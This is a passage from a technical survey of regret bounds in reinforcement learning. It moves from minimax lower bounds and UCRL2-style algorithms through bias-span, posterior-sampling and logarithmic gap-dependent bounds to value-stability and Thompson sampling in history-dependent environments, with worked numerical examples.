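*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) begins with a single state and A actions. In T steps, the agent tries at least one action no more than T/A times. Its estimate of that action's reward is uncertain by about √(A/T), so the action could be better than the others by that much without the agent noticing. If the agent misses it for T steps, its regret is about T·√(A/T) = √(AT).

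Jaksch and colleagues extend this idea to MDPs by combining S/2 two-state pieces. Each piece has a bad state with reward 0 and a good state with reward 1. Every action in the good state leads back to the bad one with probability q = 4/D. Every action in the bad state leads to the good one with the same probability, except for one secret action in one of the pieces, which does so with probability q + ε. Additional actions with reward 0 connect the bad states, so the agent can move between pieces. Across all pieces, there are about SA/4 candidates for the secret action.

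To tell q + ε from q, the agent needs about q/ε² attempts per candidate, or about SA·q/ε² steps in total. If ε is around √(SAq/T), the search takes about all T steps. The agent earns 1/2 per step on average without the secret action and about ε/(4q) more with it. The loss over T steps is therefore of order √(SAT/q), or √(DSAT), since D is of order 1/q.

For example, with 100 candidates, q = 0.1 and T = 1,000,000, ε in the proof is 0.0006. The secret action succeeds 10.06% of the time instead of 10%, and missing it adds about 1,600 to the regret over the million steps.

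UCRL2's bound is higher than this lower bound by a factor of √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms. Bartlett and Tewari sketched a proof that part of this gap is unavoidable, with a lower bound proportional to the one-way diameter instead of its square root. Osband and Van Roy found that standard proof methods give only the square root, and they suspect the sketch counts some regret twice. A wrong action can add as much regret as the one-way diameter, but this regret accumulates over many steps, by at most 1 in each. The sketch counts the full amount again for those later steps. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm achieves √(DSAT), and more recent algorithms do so up to logarithmic factors, once T is large enough.

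### How long the agent must run before the bound helps

For the commuter's bicycle (D = 10, S = 2, A = 2, δ = 0.05), the UCRL2 bound falls below T only after about 18 million steps, and guaranteeing a small loss takes much longer:

| Guaranteed average loss per step | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 18 million |
| below 0.1 | 2.3 billion |
| below 0.01 | 270 billion |

The number of steps needed grows with D², so with D = 100 the bound falls below T only after 2.3 billion steps. Greater certainty requires comparatively few extra steps, since reducing δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises the first threshold from 18 million to 29 million.

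With S = A = 10 (the smallest values the lower bound allows), D = 20 and a billion steps, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 21,000 on some MDP. The upper bound for UCRL2 is 3.3 billion, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of a billion. The two theorems therefore show only that UCRL2's worst-case regret is between 21,000 and a billion.

An asymptotic guarantee is even less informative, because it holds whether the average loss becomes small after a thousand steps or a trillion. To assess an agent with a limited lifespan, we need either a regret bound below T with explicit constants or experiments on similar tasks.

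### From the diameter to the bias span

If Low gives a reward of 0.8 instead of 0 in the two-state example, D is still 10 but the bias span is only 2. The UCRL2 proof cannot use this smaller span, because it needs D to bound the span of the values u in the most favourable MDP, which may be much larger than the span in the true MDP.

REGAL, the algorithm of Bartlett and Tewari, changes step 3. It picks the plausible MDP that maximizes

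ρ*(M) − C·sp(h*(M)),

where C is a positive number. The second term penalizes MDPs in which it matters a lot where the agent starts. With suitable values of C, the regret is Õ(sp(h*)·S·√(AT)), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. This also covers weakly communicating MDPs with an infinite D, where UCRL2 may keep expecting to reach states that it can never enter.

The right C depends on how often the agent will visit each state during the next phase, which isn't known in advance. Bartlett and Tewari therefore offer a second version, REGAL.C, in which the user supplies a number c and the algorithm considers only plausible MDPs with a span of at most c. If c is at least the true span, the regret is Õ(cS√(AT)). If c is too small, the true MDP is excluded and the guarantee no longer holds. A third version, REGAL.D, doesn't need c because it uses an estimate of each phase's length,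 but Fruit and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of its bound.

REGAL.C's regret bound still has a factor of S where the lower bound has √S. The extra √S arises because UCRL2 and REGAL allow for errors in a whole probability distribution, although the regret depends only on certain expected values. Suppose 1,000 states are equally likely to come next and the agent has observed 100 transitions. At least 900 states have not appeared, so the absolute differences between observed frequencies and true probabilities sum to at least 1.8, out of a maximum of 2. But if each state has a value between 0 and 2, fixed before the data are collected, the observed average value exceeds the true one by more than 0.25 with a probability of at most 5%, however many states there are.

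*Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) uses a counterexample to show that Agrawal and Jia's 2017 proof of an Õ(D√(SAT)) regret bound is wrong. The proof relies on a lemma that allows the values to depend on the data but bounds the error as if they were fixed in advance.

The agent does not know the true bias h*, so the 2019 paper's algorithm, EBF, estimates it from the data. For example, if an agent earns about 2 less reward on each trip from Low to High than its long-run average would give over the same time, then the bias of High must be about 2 higher than that of Low. EBF reaches the best possible rate, Õ(√(sp(h*)SAT)), but it needs the span in advance, and nobody knows how to carry out its optimization efficiently.

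*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) removes both obstacles. Its algorithm, PMEVI-DT, keeps the phases and plausible sets of UCRL2 and adds two corrections to value iteration. First, it adjusts u after every round so that the differences between states agree with the biases the agent has estimated so far. Second, it limits how far the assumed transition probabilities can raise the expected next value above its value under the observed frequencies. The limit depends on how much the next value varies, so it is tight for actions with nearly certain outcomes.

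The regret of PMEVI-DT has two parts, which without constants and logarithms are

√(cSAT) + c·S^(5/2)·A^(3/2)·T^(9/20),

for any c that is at least the span and satisfies T ≥ c⁵. The user does not have to supply c. In the limit only the first part matters, because T^(9/20) grows more slowly than √T. But the difference in growth is tiny. At T = 10²⁰, √T is only ten times as large as T^(9/20). Zamir and colleagues work out that the first part dominates only when T is at least sp(h*)¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰. For the two-state example with a span of 2, that is about 10²¹ steps.

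Their own algorithm, FOCUS, improves greatly on this. It treats the task as a discounted one with γ = 1 − 1/T, which adds at most twice the bias span to the regret. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, instead of searching through plausible MDPs, and caps all values at a set amount above the lowest one. The following table compares the algorithms. The last column gives the number of steps each one needs to reach the best possible rate in the example with S = A = 2, D = 10 and a span of 2.

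| Algorithm | Regret grows like | Needs the span? | Efficient? | Best rate from T = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | DS√(AT) | no | yes | never |
| REGAL.C | sp(h*)·S√(AT) | yes | no | never |
| EBF | √(sp(h*)SAT) | yes | no | 290,000 |
| PMEVI-DT | √(sp(h*)SAT) | no | yes | 10²¹ |
| FOCUS with known span | √(sp(h*)SAT) | yes | yes | 32 |
| FOCUS with unknown span | √((sp(h*)+1)SAT) | no | yes | 64 |

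The entries ignore constants and logarithms, so they don't imply that FOCUS would learn much in 64 steps. But they show how much two algorithms with the same leading term can differ.

FOCUS's regret is also lower in more predictable environments. If every action has a deterministic outcome and the span is known, its regret is of order sp(h*)·SA and grows only logarithmically with T, while UCRL2's bound still grows with √T.

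When the span is known, the part of FOCUS's regret that does not grow with √T is of order sp(h*)·S²A. Zamir and colleagues prove that when the span is unknown, no algorithm can get this part below roughly sp(h*)²·SA. For a span of 1,000 with ten states and ten actions, these expressions equal 1 million and 100 million. To prove this limit, they construct two communicating MDPs with very different spans and show that no single algorithm can get below it in both.

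### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling uses a randomly drawn MDP instead of the most favourable plausible one. The agent starts with a prior over MDPs and updates it as data come in. At the start of each phase, it draws one MDP from the updated distribution and follows that MDP's optimal policy. It tends to explore where it is uncertain, because different draws then lead to different policies, and it stops exploring as the distribution narrows.

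The analysis resembles that of UCRL2 but does not need optimism. Given everything the agent has observed, the true MDP and the one it draws have the same probability distribution, so the best achievable reward is the same on average in both. The expected regret is therefore the average difference between the policy's reward in the drawn MDP and its reward in the true one. As with UCRL2, this difference depends on errors in the transition probabilities and on how much values differ between states.

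The two distributions match only if the prior correctly describes how likely each MDP is to be the true one, so the result bounds Bayesian regret. Boone and Zhang list a Bayesian regret of order DS√(AT) for posterior sampling, the same as UCRL2's worst-case rate. They note that guarantees for such methods are usually Bayesian, but also cite a 2023 paper in which Agrawal and Jia combine posterior sampling with optimism and get a high-probability bound proportional to S.

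If the environment resets, the agent can draw a new MDP at the start of each episode. A continuing task has no episodes, and drawing a new MDP at every step can make exploration very slow. Suppose the agent is in the middle of a corridor, with a reward that is equally likely to be 10 steps to the left or 10 steps to the right. If it draws a new MDP at every step, it wanders at random and takes 100 steps on average to reach either end. If it keeps each MDP for 10 steps, it reaches an end in 10. In continuing tasks, posterior sampling therefore needs phases too. They can have a fixed length or end when the agent has collected enough new data, as in UCRL2.

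### What resets contribute

In an episodic task with H steps per episode, the total regret is the best expected reward minus the expected reward of the agent's policy, summed over episodes. The bounds do not require the states to communicate, because the agent returns to the start after at most H steps whatever it does. Two situations can therefore differ in value by at most H, so the episode length replaces the bias span in the bounds.

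*Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proves a bound of Õ(H√(SAT)), where T is the total number of steps over all episodes. This is smaller than the bound from the UCRL2 analysis by a factor of √S. The proof measures the error in the estimated transition probabilities by its effect on the expected optimal value of the next state. Because the optimal values do not depend on the data, the proof does not need to bound the error in the whole distribution.

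The minimax rate, the lowest worst-case rate any algorithm can achieve, is √(HSAT) up to logarithmic factors if the transition probabilities are the same at every step of an episode. Replacing the bias span with H in √(sp(h*)SAT) gives the same expression. With H = 10, S = A = 2 and 1,000 episodes, √(HSAT) is about 630 and H√(SAT) is 2,000, ignoring constants.

If the transition probabilities can change from step to step within an episode, the agent has more to learn. Osband and Van Roy describe how to treat an episodic task as an ordinary MDP by including the step number in the state, which turns S states into SH. Replacing S with SH in √(HSAT) gives H√(SAT), the minimax rate for this harder problem.

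### Long lifetimes without resets

Kosoy studies posterior sampling in discounted tasks without resets and lets γ tend to 1. The agent knows the reward in each state but not the transition probabilities, and it draws a new hypothesis after phases of a fixed length. For γ close to 1, the normalized Bayesian regret is at most a universal constant times

τ · D_loc · √(D_RVO · (D_MB + 1) · (1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ))).

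Here τ is the maximal bias span, the largest difference in total discounted reward between two starting states in any hypothesis, in the limit as γ tends to 1. Over a lifespan of t = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the total loss grows like √(t·log t), much as in the undiscounted bounds.

The other three quantities measure how complicated the hypothesis class is, and they take the place of S and A:

- D_loc, the local dimension, counts how many independent directions the hypotheses' predictions span for a single state and action. It is never more than S or the number of hypotheses.
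- D_RVO is the length of the longest sequence of state–action pairs in which each pair can still surprise the agent. A pair can do so if two hypotheses that nearly agree on all earlier pairs clearly disagree on this one.
- D_MB measures how fast the number of hypotheses needed to approximate the whole class grows as one demands more precision. For a finite class it is zero.

Suppose a robot works in a warehouse with a million locations and has three candidate floor plans. D_loc and D_RVO are then at most 3, and D_MB is 0, so the three dimensions together contribute a factor of at most 3√3, or about 5. The corresponding factor in the UCRL2 bound, S√A, is at least a million.

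The advantage depends on the robot having such specific hypotheses. If the class contains all possible transition probabilities for S states and A actions, the general bounds on the three dimensions give a factor of about S^(5/2)·A, which is worse than UCRL2's. The result also holds only in the limit and has an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many steps it takes for the regret to become small.

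The bound requires τ to be finite, so the best long-run average reward must be the same from every state in every hypothesis. This excludes any hypothesis with a trap, even one that a careful agent could easily avoid. It also excludes some environments in which no mistake is possible. Suppose every action in the first state tosses a fair coin, and the agent then receives 1 forever after heads or 0 forever after tails. The agent can't influence the outcome, so it incurs no expected regret, but τ is infinite because the two later states have different long-run average rewards. Kosoy would like to require only a weaker condition, under which the agent may lose long-term value through bad luck as long as its actions do not lower that value in expectation.

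An infinite class can violate the condition even if every state is reachable in every hypothesis. For example, a state with reward 0 might have an exit to a state with reward 1, and the agent might know only that the exit opens with some positive probability. The bias span is finite for each probability but grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so τ is infinite. UCRL2 can handle this class because its bound uses the diameter of the true MDP. Kosoy's bound uses one number for all hypotheses, so the agent's designer must rule out extremely rare exits beforehand.

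## Logarithmic bounds and the assumptions behind them

In a single fixed MDP, regret can grow as slowly as a constant times log T, even though the worst-case regret over the class of MDPs grows like √T. The constant depends on how much evidence the agent needs to rule out MDPs with a different best policy, and on how much reward it gives up to collect that evidence.

### A bandit with a gap of 0.1

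Suppose a bandit has two arms, and each pull pays either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, so pulling arm 2 instead of arm 1 loses 0.1 on average.

An agent that never pulls arm 2 has no regret here, but it would have linear regret if arm 2 gave a reward with probability 0.6. To exclude agents that do well only by luck, lower bounds cover only consistent agents. An agent is consistent if its regret in every environment of the class grows more slowly than any positive power of T, even T^0.01.

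A consistent agent has to pull arm 2 often enough to be sure that it isn't the better arm. Suppose arm 2 actually paid with a probability just above 0.5. The chance that n pulls would still look like those of a 0.4 arm is about e^(−0.0201n). The number 0.0201 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

0.4·ln(0.4/0.5) + 0.6·ln(0.6/0.5),

which measures how much evidence one pull provides on average. An agent that wrongly abandons the better arm loses reward on almost every later step, so it can only afford to do this with a probability of about 1/T. That takes ln T/0.0201 pulls, or 457 for T = 10,000 and 686 for T = 1,000,000. The regret is a tenth of that, 46 and 69.

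If the gap g is small and both arms give a reward about half the time, the divergence is close to 2g² and the regret is about ln T/(2g). The regret also can't exceed g·T, the loss from pulling the worse arm every time. The table shows the smaller of the two.

| Gap | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | T = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 69 | 92 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 691 | 921 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 9,210 |
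| 0.0001 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

In every row, growth eventually becomes logarithmic in T. But the largest number in each column grows as √T, rising tenfold when T rises a hundredfold, because the worst-case gap shrinks as T grows.

### The lower bound for ergodic MDPs

Lai and Robbins proved the bandit bound in 1985, and Burnetas and Katehakis extended it to ergodic MDPs in 1997. *IMED-RL* (Pesquerel and Maillard, 2022) restates the extended bound using two quantities for each state s and action a.

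The gap Δ(s,a) is the amount by which a falls short in the optimality equation:

Δ(s,a) = ρ* + h(s) − (mean reward + expected h of the next state).

The best action has a gap of zero. An agent's expected regret is the sum of the gaps of all the actions it takes, apart from a bounded amount.

The other quantity, K(s,a), measures how hard it is to rule out that action a is the best one in state s. It is the smallest KL divergence between the true distribution of rewards and next states and any permitted distribution that would make action a better than the current best action.

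In the limit of large T, a consistent agent takes each suboptimal action a in state s at least log T/K(s,a) times. Its regret is therefore at least

log T · Σ Δ(s,a)/K(s,a),

where the sum covers the suboptimal actions that some permitted distribution would make optimal. The agent does not have to keep trying the others. If the best arm of a bandit with rewards in [0,1] always pays 1, for example, no other arm can beat it and the constant is 0.

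In the slipping version of the two-state example, "stay" fails with probability 0.01 and "move" succeeds with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not these probabilities. Staying in Low has a gap of 0.82. It would be the better action if it led to High with probability above 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the divergence between these two cases is 0.071. A consistent agent must therefore try staying in Low about 14·ln T times, or 194 times in a million steps. The same calculation for moving in High gives 96 times. Together these mistakes produce a regret of 17.1·ln T, or about 237 after a million steps. UCRL2's logarithmic bound is much looser, since its factor D²S²A/g is about 2,000 here before the numerical constant is included.

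### An algorithm that matches it

IMED-RL, the algorithm of Pesquerel and Maillard, estimates K(s,a) from its data and counts how often it has taken each action. In the current state it takes the action with the smallest value of

N·K + log N,

where N is the action's count. For the action that looks best, K is 0 and only log N remains. For any other action, e^(−N·K) approximates the probability that it is the best one after all. The rule tries an action again when its share of the tries in that state falls too far below this probability. Pesquerel and Maillard prove that the regret of IMED-RL matches the lower bound as T grows, including the constant.

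For a finite T, regret can be lower than the formula's value. In the two-armed bandit, the IMED-RL rule with accurate estimates gives arm 2 about 195 of the first 10,000 pulls, compared with 457 from the formula. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, note that simple bandit algorithms can stay below the asymptotic lower bound even over long horizons. The asymptotic bound therefore does not give a minimum regret for an agent that runs for a limited time.

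IMED-RL compares only the actions available in the current state. It doesn't need to plan routes to rarely visited states because every policy in an ergodic MDP brings the agent back to every state, so each state works much like a separate bandit.

Ergodicity also keeps the algorithm's estimates meaningful. IMED-RL calculates the bias h using only the actions it has tried often enough, and an ergodic MDP remains ergodic when some actions are left out. Without slips, the two-state example would lose this property, because High would appear unreachable if the agent ignored "move" in Low for lack of data.

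Restricting the policies can make a communicating MDP ergodic. If the agent must take every action with some minimum probability, it keeps visiting every state. However, regret is then measured against the best restricted policy, which is a weaker benchmark. In the two-state example without slips, a minimum of 1% per action lowers the best average reward from 1 to 0.99, so an agent that matches the benchmark still loses 0.01 per step compared with the true optimum.

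Boone and Maillard show that the formula still gives the lower bound without full ergodicity, as long as a single optimal policy keeps visiting every state.

### When exploration requires travel

In a communicating MDP, an agent that follows its best policy may never visit some states again, so it has to visit them deliberately to collect evidence about them. Boone and Maillard give an example with two states and deterministic transitions. In state 1, the agent can stay for an average reward of 2/3 or go to state 2 for an average reward of 1/3. The only action in state 2 leads back to state 1 and gives an average reward of 2/3. A round trip averages 1/2 per step, so the agent should stay in state 1.

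To be sure of this, the agent must rule out that the round trip averages more than 2/3. Every return leg needs an outward leg, so the agent sees both equally often and must rule out that both rewards are somewhat higher than they seem. This takes about 7.7·log T round trips, and the regret is 2.6·log T. The regret would be 1.4·log T if the agent could observe the return leg separately. Taken alone, that leg has a gap of 0, so the agent could observe it as often as it liked without adding regret, and only the reward of the outward leg would remain in doubt.

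The general lower bound is K(M)·log T, where K(M) is the cost of the cheapest sufficient exploration plan. A plan gives a number μ(s,a) for each state and action, meaning that the agent takes a in s about μ(s,a)·log T times. Its cost is the sum of μ(s,a)·Δ(s,a), and it has to meet two conditions:

- The agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it.
- For every confusing MDP, the sum of μ(s,a) times the KL divergence between the true MDP and the confusing one at (s,a) must be at least 1.

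A confusing MDP matches the true one on everything the agent sees while acting optimally in the long run, but the two share no optimal policies. In an ergodic MDP, the travel condition adds nothing to the bound, and the formula reduces to that of Burnetas and Katehakis.

Travel raises the constant only if the agent can't collect much evidence per trip. In a bandit with a fixed penalty for switching arms, the agent can incur the penalty once and then pull the new arm many times. Boone and Maillard recover a 1988 result that such a penalty does not change the constant.

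### Checking the optimal regions

A consistent agent must also take every optimal action more often than any constant times log T, if the class includes MDPs in which that action gives a very slightly higher reward. Boone and Maillard call this co-exploration. This happens automatically if one optimal policy covers all the optimal actions. Otherwise, the agent may have to travel between equally good regions.

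*Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* (Ortner) gives an example with two states. In each state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1/2 or switch to the other state for a reward of 0. Suppose the agent always heads for the state whose reward could plausibly be higher. Each stay narrows the plausible range for the current state's reward, so the other state's reward soon has the higher plausible value, and the agent switches every third step. Its average reward is therefore at most 1/3, and its regret grows linearly even though staying in either state is optimal.

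UCRL2 avoids this by committing to phases, but it still switches about log T times. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* shows that even this is too many. If only the two rewards for staying are uncertain, the agent gets all the evidence it needs while acting optimally. K(M) is then 0, and the best possible regret grows more slowly than log T. The paper therefore has the agent travel only when the count for the other region falls below the square root of the count for the current one. The number of trips then grows roughly like log log T, so the agent makes only a handful in a million steps.

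### The constant is hard to compute

In an ergodic MDP, changing a single action is enough to make a confusing MDP. In a communicating MDP, it may take many changes at once, and the agent has to find the combination that is hardest to rule out. Boone and Maillard show that this search can encode the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Each item corresponds to a possible change to the MDP, its value to the resulting increase in average reward, and its weight to the evidence against the change.

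Checking whether a given exploration plan is sufficient is therefore coNP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method. Computing the constant is even harder. However, the proofs use classes made up of separate alternatives, and the question is open for convex classes, which contain every mixture of any two of their members. The most common case, the class of all MDPs with given states and actions, is convex, so the hardness result does not settle it.

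Four months later, Boone matched the lower bound with an algorithm called ECoE*, whose regret in every communicating MDP is K(M)·log T plus slower-growing terms. The proof assumes an oracle that instantly solves the optimization problems behind K(M), some of which are NP-hard.

ECoE* must also handle jumps in K(M). In one of Boone's examples, K(M) is about 1.1 when two options are exactly equal, but about 50 when their rewards differ by 0.01. No finite amount of data is enough to distinguish exact equality from a sufficiently small difference. ECoE* therefore treats actions as optimal if their estimated gap is below a threshold, which it lowers over time.

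With the schedule in the paper, the threshold at step t is 1/(ln ln t), or 0.38 after a million steps. In the bandit with a gap of 0.1, ECoE* would treat both arms as optimal and pull them equally often until the threshold fell below 0.1, which would take about 10^9566 steps. A faster schedule might also work, but the theorem proves only what is possible in the limit.

For bandits, one algorithm can achieve both the best constant in front of log T and the best worst-case rate. Boone and Maillard conjecture that this is impossible for MDPs.

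### Known or deterministic transitions

Logarithmic bounds are easier to get if the agent only has to learn the rewards. Ortner's UCycle algorithm applies to communicating MDPs in which every action has a fixed outcome and the agent knows this. It first tries every action once, which reveals the whole transition graph. In such a graph, the best policy is to repeat the cycle with the highest average reward. UCycle picks a cycle using optimistic estimates of the rewards and repeats that cycle until it has doubled the number of times it has taken one of the cycle's actions.

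With n state–action pairs and a gap g between the best average reward and the next best, the main part of the algorithm's regret is of order n·log T/g. Ortner proves a matching lower bound. The diameter multiplies errors in the transition probabilities, and here there are none, so it does not appear in this part. It affects only the reward lost while travelling from one cycle to the next, which happens at most n·log₂(2T/n) times. In the example with two equally good states, that is at most 76 trips in a million steps.

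Saber and colleagues allow random transitions but assume that the agent knows their probabilities. For example, a recommendation system might already know from earlier users how its recommendations affect what happens next, and need to learn only a new user's tastes. Their algorithm, IMED-KD, treats each policy as an arm of a bandit and rarely switches between policies. Its regret bound is logarithmic and holds for finite T. The bound requires a unique optimal policy, and conditions on travel times and on how many actions must change to improve a bad policy. Saber and colleagues do not aim for the best constant, because researchers suspect that achieving it is NP-hard even with known transitions.

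### When some states cannot be reached

Learning is harder when some states may be unreachable. In the two-state family from Fruit and colleagues, a risky action gives up a reward of 1/2 and leads to the better state y with probability ε. If ε is 0, UCRL2 can never rule out that ε is slightly positive, so it keeps taking the risky action forever and its regret grows linearly.

TUCRL limits this optimism by provisionally ruling out a transition to an unvisited state after enough failed tries. In the example, it takes the risky action roughly 500 times in a million steps and loses about 250, compared with 500,000 for UCRL2.

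Ruling out transitions in this way can exclude the true MDP, which would normally invalidate the proof. Fruit and colleagues show that if some states remain unvisited after an initial period, either the agent has already found every state it can reach or at least one transition to an unvisited state is still allowed. In the first case, the algorithm has excluded only impossible transitions. In the second, it plans as if it could earn the maximum reward forever, so its plan is still optimistic.

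The resulting regret bound, without constants and logarithms, is

D_C·√(Γ·S_C·A·T) + D_C²·S³·A.

D_C is the diameter of the part of the MDP the agent can reach, S_C is the number of states in that part, and Γ is the largest number of possible next states there. Unreachable states affect only the second term, which covers an initial period when regret may be linear. The bound also applies to general MDPs, as long as the agent can return to its starting state from any state it can reach.

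TUCRL has logarithmic regret in the long run if the MDP is communicating. But Fruit and colleagues prove that if some states may be unreachable, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret unless its regret first grows linearly for an exponentially long time. In the two-state family, for example, suppose an agent has a regret of at most 5·ln T when ε = 0. Each risky action adds 1/2 to its regret, so it can take at most 10·ln T of them. But if ε is actually 1/1,000, it needs about 1,000 risky actions to reach y, and it will not have taken that many until ln T is about 100, or T is about 10^43. Until then, its regret will probably grow by 1/2 per step. An agent that takes √T/2 risky actions gets to 1,000 after only four million steps.

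Boone and Maillard conjecture that their lower bound is essentially the same for weakly communicating MDPs. If we apply their formula to the two-state family with ε = 0, the constant is infinite, because ruling out ever smaller values of ε takes ever more attempts. This agrees with the impossibility result. If the agent knows that every state is reachable, it can avoid the problem by trying until it finds y.

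### Assumptions and attainable rates

Regret can still grow logarithmically when the environment resets after each episode. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) considers episodic MDPs in which d known features describe each state and action. For every algorithm, there is such an MDP with smallest gap Δ in which, for large enough K, the expected regret after K episodes of H steps is at least of order dH³·log K/Δ. Some published bounds do not grow with K, but they hold only with high probability and do not limit the expected regret.

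The table shows how slowly regret can grow in a single, fixed environment. Worst-case regret over each class grows at least as fast as √T, because every class in the table includes bandits.

| What the agent can assume | Best attainable growth | Algorithm and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy keeps visiting every state (ergodic) | log T, with an explicit constant | IMED-RL, exact in the limit |
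| Every state is reachable (communicating) | log T, with a constant that can be hard to compute | ECoE*, exact in the limit but needs an oracle |
| Communicating, with deterministic transitions | log T | UCycle, whose main term matches the lower bound |
| Communicating, with known transition probabilities | log T | IMED-KD, under further conditions and without the best constant |
| Some states may be unreachable, but the agent can always return to its start | log T only after an exponentially long linear phase | TUCRL, which achieves √T after a much shorter one |
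| The environment resets after each episode | log of the number of episodes | Any algorithm with a logarithmic episodic bound |
| Traps are possible and the agent has no help or prior knowledge | T in at least one environment | None |

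## Environments that depend on the whole history

The bounds for MDPs depend on the number of states and rely on the agent returning to them. If the next observation can depend on everything that has happened so far, the only state certain to contain enough information is the complete history, and no history occurs twice. S and D are then infinite, so the MDP bounds are vacuous. Theorems for such environments need other assumptions, and their guarantees are weaker because most describe what an agent achieves in the limit, not how fast it gets there.

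### Histories instead of states

At step t, the history h_t contains all the agent's earlier actions, observations and rewards, and both the policy and the environment may depend on all of it. Marcus Hutter began working in this setting in 2000 with AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that assigns positive prior probability to every computable environment. He and his collaborators proved most of the results below.

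The hypothesis class must be countable, because several of the proofs divide by the prior probability of an environment. The class of computable environments qualifies, since each corresponds to a program and programs can be listed. Families with a continuous parameter, such as all MDPs with given states and actions, are uncountable and so are excluded, but the MDPs in such a family whose probabilities are rational numbers form a countable class.

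### Value-stability

A broad class of environments needs a condition that excludes traps. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, propose one that compares two people. Person A takes k arbitrary actions, then finds out what the environment is and acts as well as possible from there. Person B acts optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can catch up with B while losing an amount of reward that grows more slowly than k.

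More exactly, let V* be the best long-run average reward, and let B's rewards be a fixed sequence of numbers whose average tends to V*. After every history of k steps, A must have a policy for which

P(B's reward over the next n steps − A's reward > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε).

Here d(k, ε) is the reward lost while catching up, and d(k, ε)/k must tend to zero as k grows. The term nε allows for chance fluctuations. The probabilities φ(n, ε) must have a finite sum over n and must not depend on the history.

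Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the average reward V* in every member with probability 1. If the environments are deterministic, the agent works through a list of hypotheses. It acts optimally under the first one until its average reward is close to what that hypothesis predicts, then tries the next hypothesis that predicts a higher average. If the higher reward does not arrive, the agent discards the new hypothesis. If it does arrive, the agent switches between the two with increasing precision until the data contradict one of them. Eventually the current hypothesis is the true one. The agent still tests more promising hypotheses after that, but these tests lower its average by less and less, because it can catch up with a loss of d(k, ε).

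In random environments, the agent discards a hypothesis when the history's probability under that hypothesis becomes tiny compared with the average over the whole class, because data rarely rule out a hypothesis with certainty.

All finite communicating MDPs, which Ryabko and Hutter (2008) call ergodic, are value-stable because the reward lost while catching up doesn't grow with k at all. Value-stable environments can also have infinitely many states. Their paper, *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, describes an infinite row of slot machines. The agent can play the machine in front of it, move one machine up, or move down. Suppose machine 0 always pays 1 and the others pay nothing. If moving down leads straight to machine 0, an agent that has moved up k times needs one step to return. If it leads down one machine at a time, the agent needs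 k steps, so this version is not value-stable even though the agent can always get back.

### How far the condition is necessary

The 2008 paper gives an example in which a catching-up loss proportional to k is too large. With rewards rescaled to [0,1], the example has two actions, a and b. In the base environment, a always gives a reward of 1/2 and b always gives 0. The other environments are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment s, b starts to give a reward of 1 once the agent has taken a at least s times and has then taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total.

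No mistake in these environments is permanent. An agent that has taken a 1,000 times and learns that it is in environment 7 can take b 1,001 times and earn 1 per step from then on. But an agent that doesn't know its environment has to keep making such attempts, because a failed attempt after 1,000 a's rules out only environments 1 to 1,000. In the base environment, more than half of all steps taken by the end of each attempt have paid nothing, so the agent's average reward repeatedly falls below 1/4, while the best average is 1/2. No policy reaches the best average in every environment of this class.

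Value-stability is sufficient for a class to be manageable, but not necessary. Without the base environment, the remaining environments are still not value-stable, but an agent can repeat its attempts until one succeeds and then take b forever. Ryabko and Hutter show only that the condition cannot be relaxed for countable classes in general.

They also show that value-stability alone is not enough for uncountable classes. For example, an agent might earn a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of the next bit in a fixed sequence. Its predictions don't affect the sequence, so a wrong one doesn't reduce the rewards it can earn later. But for every deterministic policy there is a sequence on which every prediction is wrong.

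### Thompson sampling with a long commitment

Leike and colleagues measure success by discounted reward. They give each step t its own weight γ_t, where the weights have a finite sum, and write Γ_t for the total weight from step t onwards. The value of a policy π after history h_t is

V^π(h_t) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t·r_t + γ_{t+1}·r_{t+1} + … | h_t],

and V*(h_t) is the highest value of any policy after that history. Dividing by Γ_t keeps values between 0 and 1 however late it is. The effective horizon H_t(ε) is the number of steps after which less than a share ε of the remaining weight is left. For γ_t = 0.99^t and ε = 0.01 it is always 459 steps.

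The agent uses Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling). In each phase it draws an environment from the posterior (the updated prior) and follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon H_t(ε_t), where ε_t slowly tends to zero. Following one policy for this long lets the agent find rewards that come only after many unrewarded actions. Any reward beyond the effective horizon has a weight of less than ε_t, so the agent can leave it to a later phase.

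The paper's first theorem is that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, which means that in every environment of the class, the expected value of V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) tends to zero, where h_t is the history that the agent itself has produced. The theorem doesn't require mistakes to be reversible. The agent may keep making bad choices forever, as long as they become less and less probable.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) explains the intuition by sorting the environments that the agent might draw. Some have an optimal policy that also works well in the true environment, so drawing one of these does no harm. Others predict more reward than the true environment can give, and the agent loses confidence in them when it follows their policies and earns less. The rest predict too little reward. The agent may still find them plausible while it follows their policies,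 but it loses confidence in them when it draws a better environment and earns more than they predicted.

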